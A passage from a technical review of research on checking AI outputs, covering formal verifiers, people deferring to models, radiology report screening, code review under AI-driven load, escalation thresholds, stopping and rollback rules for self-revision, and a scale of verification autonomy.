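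The failures also show the risk of removing a checker. Six of the 15 programs failed only Dafny, and two failed only Isabelle. FORGE would have reported each of these eight as verified without the checker that rejected it. No program failed only FDR4, so removing it would not have changed any of these verdicts. In one of the full runs, the program for a robot that searches for chemical leaks had a final state with no operation defined for it. Dafny and FDR4 accepted the program, but Isabelle rejected it.

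Even three formal verifiers can pass a faulty program without making a mistake in logic if they check the wrong thing. An early version of FORGE generated empty requirements, such as the condition "True", which every program meets. Wei and colleagues replaced these requirements and added an audit to detect any that remained. The verifiers also check a model extracted from the Java code, and there is no proof yet that the extraction preserves the program's meaning.

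### People who research a model's answers

People can catch errors that no program can test for, but they may also defer to a model that seems to know more than they do. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model did alone or than they did without it. This seemed to show that people can make good use of a model they can't fully trust.

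*Confirmation Bias*, an AAAI conference paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), reanalyzed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people may have given their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 percent of the questions, and the model is right on 70 percent of them, including 70 percent of those the person doesn't know. With this strategy, the person gets 79 percent right without detecting any errors in the model's reasoning. The advantage over the model alone disappears if a later model also knows everything the person knows.

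In the transcripts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This fits the proposed strategy, but harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full and so could seldom have answered on their own.

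Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with people. In the first, 192 participants answered two-option questions with help from a model that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants who only talked to the model were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options were right 73 percent of the time. An extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model had answered incorrectly.

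The main experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first stated how confident they were in each option, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final judgment. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

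Participants with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have given 75 percent. Each question had only two options, so rejecting GPT-4's answer meant choosing the other one. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so a person who rejected 10 percent of its right answers would have had to reject 30 percent of its wrong ones to match its accuracy.

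Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took this as a sign that it was right. Experts looked at the research questions written for GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and thought that only 39 percent were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

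Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but no group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. Participants may also have found misleading information or not understood what they found. The results apply to people without expertise in the subject, and a surgeon or a lawyer might have caught more errors.

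### Fewer alerts for radiologists

Human reviewers also have limited time, and false alarms use it up. A model that proofreads radiology reports raises many false alarms because nearly all the reports it checks are correct.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, compared three ways of screening 1,000 stored reports. The first used a single prompt to OpenAI's o3. The second added a smaller model to remove headers and other irrelevant text beforehand. The third kept that step and gave o3 separate prompts for finding possible errors and for rejecting false alarms. Physicians then judged every flagged report.

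| Version | Reports flagged | Real errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 191 | 12 | 6.3% |
| Text cleanup, then one prompt | 164 | 13 | 7.9% |
| Text cleanup, then separate detection and verification | 88 | 14 | 15.9% |

Kim and colleagues describe this as a reduction from 192 to 88 reports that need human review, although the counts for the simplest version add up to 191. The full version flagged fewer reports but still found every error that the other two had found. But the physicians examined only flagged reports, so the study can't show how many errors all three versions missed.

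It is also unclear how much the verification step contributed, because the paper gives 88 as both the number of possible errors sent to verification and the number of reports that people had to review. If verification removed few of them, most of the reduction came from giving detection its own prompt. Testing cleanup and detection without verification would have shown how much each change contributed.

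The reduction in work may be smaller than the reduction in alerts. Kim and colleagues assume that every alert takes the same time to review, but acknowledge that the remaining alerts may take longer. In a sample of 30 remaining false alarms, 16 involved clinically equivalent wording, which takes medical knowledge to recognize. If each remaining alert took 2.2 times as long to judge as an average alert from the simplest version, the savings in review time would disappear.

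### Code review under a growing load

The best record of human checking in production comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

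The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the company relied more on automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
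| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Because there were so many more pull requests, the number with a human comment still rose by roughly two-thirds. The number without one roughly quadrupled.

The record does not show whether reviewers were tired. They may have approved changes more quickly because they were overloaded, they trusted the automated reviewer, or the changes needed less discussion. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Measuring fatigue would require other data, such as how long reviewers spent on each change and how many planted errors they caught at different times of day.

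The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was accepted, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that automated review replaced human review without loss. The models that wrote the code improved over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of weaker checking, and some defects take longer than two weeks to appear. The company also didn't keep a comparable group of changes under the old review process.

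Other records suggest that human review of AI-written code is often thin. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and reported that 61.4 percent had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 22.6 percent, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9 percent. Of the human comments, 28 percent were instructions to an agent. These figures probably understate how much people looked at the code, because someone may have read a change before accepting it without recording a review.

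Human reviewers can take longer to agree on AI-written code than on code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 percent more rounds when the code was AI-generated. The extra rounds could be because the code had more faults, the reviewers were more careful, or developers used AI for harder changes.

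Surveys have a similar problem with cause and effect. *Level Up!* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people who review code and found that 82 percent had used AI for reviewing. The researchers looked for a relationship between using AI and struggling with the volume of reviews, but caution that a correlation can't show which causes the other. Their interviews suggest that people may turn to AI because they already have too much to review. To measure the effect of human review, a company could randomly choose which AI-written changes a person must review, then compare defects in the two groups over the following months.

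## Tests of rules for accepting, escalating and stopping

Few organizations have enough reviewers to check every output carefully. Researchers have tested several rules for rationing reviewers' attention by deciding which outputs to accept, which to send to an expensive check, and when to stop revising. Not every test compares these rules with the simplest alternative, which is to keep the model's first answer or stop after one round.

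### Two thresholds for a cheap score

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems with a weak check and a strong one. The weak check is cheap and gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, such as another model's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The strong check is expensive and settles whether the answer is right, as an expert's review might. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower threshold, and sends the rest to the strong check.

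The best thresholds depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 70 percent of answers with a score of 0.7 are right, and so on for other scores. Let the loss be 1 for using a strong check, A for accepting a wrong answer, and B for rejecting a right one. For an answer with score x, the expected loss is A(1 − x) if the system accepts it and Bx if the system rejects it. The best policy accepts, rejects or checks the answer, whichever has the smallest expected loss. If A is 10 and B is 5, the system should accept answers with scores above 0.9, reject those below 0.2, and use the strong check in between.

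The table applies these thresholds to ten answers with invented scores.

| Invented scores | Action | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 | Accept | 2 | 1 |
| 0.80, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 | Strong check | 2 | 2 |
| 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | Reject | 1 | 2 |

Kiyani and colleagues evaluate a policy by three measures:

- the type I error rate is the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check (here one of five, or 20 percent);
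- the type II error rate is the share of right answers that it rejects without a strong check (also one of five);
- the strong-check rate is the share of all answers that it sends to the strong check (four of ten, or 40 percent).

The system accepts five answers, four of them right. With a strong check on all ten, it would have accepted only the five right answers, at two and a half times the cost.

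Calibration alone does not make a weak check useful. If a model is right half the time, a checker that gives every answer a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores must also be sharp, meaning that many are close to 0 or 1.

Real scores may be neither calibrated nor sharp, so Kiyani and colleagues built an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds during use to meet a target for each error rate. If the target for type I errors is 5 percent, the upper threshold rises by 0.95 of a step each time a strong check finds a wrong answer that scored above it, and falls by 0.05 of a step each time the check finds one that scored lower. One rise cancels 19 falls, so the threshold settles where about one wrong answer in 20 scores above it.

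The algorithm can learn about mistaken acceptances only if it sometimes checks answers it would otherwise have accepted. It checks these answers at random, with a small probability, and gives the results extra weight to make up for the cases it didn't check. It treats rejections the same way.

Kiyani and colleagues prove a limit on how far the error rates can exceed their targets. The limit holds for any questions, model or weak checker, but it is loose for small samples. With 1,000 wrong answers, a 10 percent chance of a random check and a step size of 0.05, their formula allows the type I rate to exceed its target by about 35 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. But the measured rates ended between 4.3 and 5.4 percent when both targets were 5 percent.

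### How close the policy came to checking everything

In the first test, GPT-4o mini solved four-by-four Sudoku puzzles one move at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program served as the strong check by comparing the move with the puzzle's only solution.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Two thresholds, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
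| Two thresholds, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With error targets of 1 percent, the policy achieved about 90 percent of the gain from checking every move and used 46 percent fewer strong checks. With targets of 5 percent, it achieved 80 percent of the gain and used 61 percent fewer strong checks.

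The policy reduced the number of strong checks by less on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. It reached 60 percent accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent and 2.8 when every answer got a strong check. The weak scores separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly on these problems. Right answers averaged 0.64 and wrong ones 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems.

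The strong check in both tests relied on known answers. A human expert would make mistakes, and the policy would learn its thresholds from those mistakes. The accuracy comparisons also do not include a single unchecked answer as a baseline. However, Kiyani and colleagues report a base accuracy of 47.9 percent on the hardest MATH problems, which suggests that the policy gained about 12 percentage points there over stopping at the first answer.

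The system requests a fresh answer after a rejection instead of a revision, so a false alarm wastes an attempt but can't lead the model to spoil a right answer. Repeated attempts still give wrong answers more chances to slip through. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, both error rates are 5 percent, and the system keeps trying until it accepts an answer. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

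0.95p / [0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)]

This is 95 percent if p is 0.5 but only 50 percent if p is 0.05. The error targets apply to the average over all answers, so a system can meet them and still be unreliable on the problems that are hardest for its model.

### Errors that the cheap check never escalates

In the example, the wrong answer that scored 0.93 would reach the strong check only by chance. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* measured how common such errors are in a cascade, which passes a small model's rejected answers to a stronger model. The checker received each problem and solution but not the answer key, which the researchers reserved for measurement.

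The blind-spot rate is the share of wrong answers that pass the check, or one minus the catch rate *k*. If the first answers have accuracy p₀, a share (1 − p₀)(1 − k) of them is both wrong and accepted. This share is the error floor of a loop that revises only rejected answers.

With GPT-4o mini as the checker on GSM8K, the blind-spot rate rose from 12 percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55 percent for one with 14 billion. The paper suggests that stronger models make subtler mistakes. A higher blind-spot rate does not always mean more errors reach users, because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. A hypothetical model that is wrong half the time, with a blind-spot rate of 12 percent, would pass on errors in 6 percent of its answers, while one that is wrong 10 percent of the time, with a rate of 55 percent, would do so in 5.5 percent.

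The blind-spot rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted, was much lower with a better checker. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 39 percent of difficult MATH problems wrong. GPT-4o mini accepted 42 percent of those wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5 percent. These rates imply that about 16 percent of all answers were wrong and accepted with GPT-4o mini, and about 2 percent with GPT-4.1.

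GPT-4.1 sent 46 percent of the answers to the stronger model, and the paper concludes that removing the blind spot gives up the savings of a cascade. However, most of these escalations were due to the small model's errors: about 37 of the 46 percentage points were wrong answers, and only about 9 were false alarms. Even a perfect checker would have escalated 39 percent.

The paper also tested whether the small model could improve by training on the stronger model's corrections. In one run on GSM8K, the error rate among delivered answers ranged from 14 to 32 percent, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3 percent. The error rate stayed near 13 percent in a control that never retrained, so not starting the training loop would have been better.

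Because training made the real models worse, the paper could test its predicted floor on the error rate only in a simulation with a simple classifier. Initially, 43.8 percent of outputs were wrong and the checker missed 76.4 percent of these errors, so the predicted floor was 33.4 percent. After eight rounds, the error rate had fallen below this floor to 24.9 percent, because training on the detected errors also fixed some undetected ones. The final error rate was 29.6 percent when the system also trained on outputs the checker had accepted, and zero with a perfect checker.

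The simulation tested two remedies. The first used four checkers with independent blind spots and rejected an output if any of them objected. This lowered the final error rate from 25 to 14 percent but required four checks per output. The second audited a random 40 percent of outputs and lowered the error rate only to 22 percent.

Audits are much better at measuring hidden errors than at removing them. If 14 percent of delivered answers are wrong, 400 random audits will usually estimate that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. The random strong checks in the two-threshold policy also measure hidden errors. If many wrong answers have very high scores, the policy uses these checks to raise its accept threshold until most answers go to the strong check. It can then keep false acceptances near its target, but it loses most of its savings.

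### Stopping when another repair is likely to do harm

In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu and colleagues apply the break-even condition to each answer to decide when to stop revising it. Their rule, VRR-Stop, calculates the probability that an answer is right from eight verdicts on it and the checker's estimated error rates. It requests a repair only if that probability is below r/(r + b), where *r* is the fix rate and *b* is the breakage rate.

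This cutoff varied too much between two settings for one fixed confidence threshold to suit both. In a favorable setting, a repair was worth trying if the answer was less than 95 percent likely to be right. In a stress test with deliberately mismatched prompts, the cutoff was 29 percent.

VRR-Stop needs up to 300 labeled examples of answers before and after repair. VRR-Guard, a simpler rule that doesn't estimate any rates, keeps the current answer unless a revision gets at least five more favorable verdicts, out of eight, than the current answer. Like the repeated passes in the Olympiad pipeline, this margin protects against a lucky verdict. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right. The first five rows are for GSM8K, and the last is for a test of tool use.

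| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favorable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3B, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 7B, stress | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| MATH-500 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Tool use | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

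Wu and colleagues emphasize that VRR-Stop beat five fixed repairs by 60.6 points in the Qwen 3B stress test, but five repairs were a very weak baseline there. VRR-Stop scored 2.2 points higher than no repair, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the seven settings, it did better than no repair in two, equally well in two and worse in three.

VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama because the checker accepted right answers only about 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The method estimated a false-alarm rate of 7.7 percent when the true rate was 60.9 percent, so it treated rejections as strong evidence of error and sent many right answers for repair. VRR-Guard scored at most 2 points below no repair in any setting, and 7 points above it in the favorable one. It is safer when you don't know in advance whether repair will help, but it requires eight verdicts per answer.

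The stopping rule in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) measures how much the meaning changes between drafts, so that a loop can stop when the writer is only rephrasing. This is meant to avoid wasted rounds, but code that a model has stopped changing can still be wrong, as the experiment with two Python bugs showed. Hammar, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, instead weigh the expected improvement from another round against the cost of running the model, and report better cost-efficiency than earlier stopping rules.

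Some evidence supports stopping self-correction very early. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tracked up to five rounds of revision and found diminishing returns after the first. It recommends using the remaining compute for independent answers or external checks.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) lets the loop continue but keeps earlier versions in case a revision makes the answer worse. (A different group developed VRR-Stop.) After each round, the system calculates an error score from three signals: how much five sampled answers disagree, the model's stated confidence in each step, and whether the model judges that each step follows from the last. For milder errors, it asks for minimal edits, with the same aim as in-place feedback.

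Several rules then limit the damage:

- if the error score rises by more than 0.1, the system returns to the previous version;
- if the answer changes and then changes back, the system picks the version with the lowest error score;
- if the error score changes by less than 0.05, the loop stops;
- the loop never runs for more than three rounds.

On 440 reasoning tasks written for the test, GPT-4's accuracy was 58.4 percent without correction and 79.8 percent with it. Removing rollback lowered accuracy to 77.1 percent. Removing the component that decides when to stop lowered it to 76.7 percent and raised the share of tasks in which the answer switched back and forth from 3.6 to 10.3 percent.

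The experiment also compared limits on the number of rounds. Accuracy was 73.4 percent with one round, 78.2 with two, 79.8 with three and 79.6 with four. This is direct evidence that one round was too few in this system and that a fourth did not improve accuracy.

The paper reports that CyberCorrect reduced "overshoot", or harmful correction, by 41 percent compared with the best earlier method. But it counts an overshoot whenever the system's own error score rises, whether or not a right answer became wrong. The other results can be used to calculate how often right answers became wrong. CyberCorrect corrected 68.7 percent of the wrong first answers, which would have brought accuracy to 87.0 percent if it had spoiled none of the right ones. Its final accuracy was 79.8 percent, which implies that it spoiled about 12 percent of the right first answers. The same calculation gives 15 to 16 percent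 for the earlier method, so the reduction in spoiled answers was closer to one-fifth. Rollback can't help when the spoiled answer has a lower error score than the original.

CyberCorrect used an average of 14.7 model calls per task. A lighter version, which used only the sampled answers as a signal and ran for at most two rounds, reached 77.9 percent with 7.3 calls. Taking the most common of five answers gave 67.5 percent with five calls. The experiment did not include a vote over 15 answers, which would have used about as many calls as the full system.

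### Skipping rechecks that rarely find an error

Reasoning models often recheck their own intermediate results while they work. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify these rechecks in solutions to mathematics problems and found that about 85 to 95 percent only confirmed what the model had already written. These are self-checks within a single answer, but if an external checker almost always agreed, users would also have to decide whether to keep using it.

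Long and colleagues collected 10,000 earlier rechecks and recorded whether each had found an error. When a small classifier detects that the model is about to recheck a result, their system looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection. If more than 80 percent of them were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking. The table compares this method with suppressing every detected recheck, using averages over five benchmarks.

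| Model | Accuracy, no suppression | Accuracy, selective | Accuracy, all suppressed | Length saved, selective | Length saved, all suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81.0% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 82.9% | 83.5% | 81.2% | 8.9% | 12.7% |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the few that find errors are worth keeping. Selective suppression kept accuracy within a point of the original. The paper claims savings of up to 20.3 percent, but in its results that figure comes from full suppression. Selective suppression saved at most 16.8 percent on any benchmark.

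The rule is meant to reduce wasted computation, not to prevent right answers from being changed to wrong ones. For the closest alternative to stopping early, Long and colleagues cite another study's results for cutting off Qwen3 8B after its first candidate answer. This shortened the output by 29.9 percent but lowered accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 percent. That study had a different baseline accuracy, so the results are only roughly comparable.

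### Who sets the checker's standard

All of these rules assume that the checker is testing the right thing. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) proposes a classification called Verification Autonomy Levels, based on where the standard comes from and what a pass guarantees:

- at level 0, a language model declares its own standard or judges the result without an independent reference;
- at level 1, fixed rules derived from the problem or code set the standard;
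- at level 2, the check uses an independent reference, such as a known answer or a measurement;
- at levels 3 and 4, a formal system can also show that nothing is missing, for one property or for a whole domain;
- level 5 would do this for any property whatsoever, which Yin argues is impossible.

An auditor asks who declared the condition, whether a pass means only that the proposed answers are correct or also that none is missing, and for which problems the guarantee holds. In one of Yin's examples, a problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, but the model proposed only 2. The check passed because substituting 2 into the equation confirmed it. Only a comparison with the complete set of solutions could reveal that 0 was missing.

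The error detector in CyberCorrect is at level 0, because the model supplies the sampled answers, the confidence ratings and the judgments about each step. The answer keys that Kiyani and colleagues used are at level 2. Adding a second language model does not by itself raise the level, because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

Yin tested a system in which a model split mathematics problems into parts and a program verified the parts. The program had passed all 42 of its own tests. Over three runs on 20 problems, the full system solved 16, 15 and 13, while the model alone solved all 20 each time. In some cases the program checked a subproblem that the model had set up wrongly, and in others it was never given the final answer. Stopping at the first answer was clearly better here, but the system could not have improved on the model's perfect score.

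No one has shown that the audit improves accuracy, and Yin calls its benefit a hypothesis. A checker's level doesn't measure its reliability. In a test of NeMo Guardrails, an open-source tool for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, a level 0 input filter blocked every attack in both sets of 30 attempts. Assigning levels also takes judgment. Language models that classified the same checkers mostly agreed with one another but only moderately with Yin, and no independent human raters have tried the classification.
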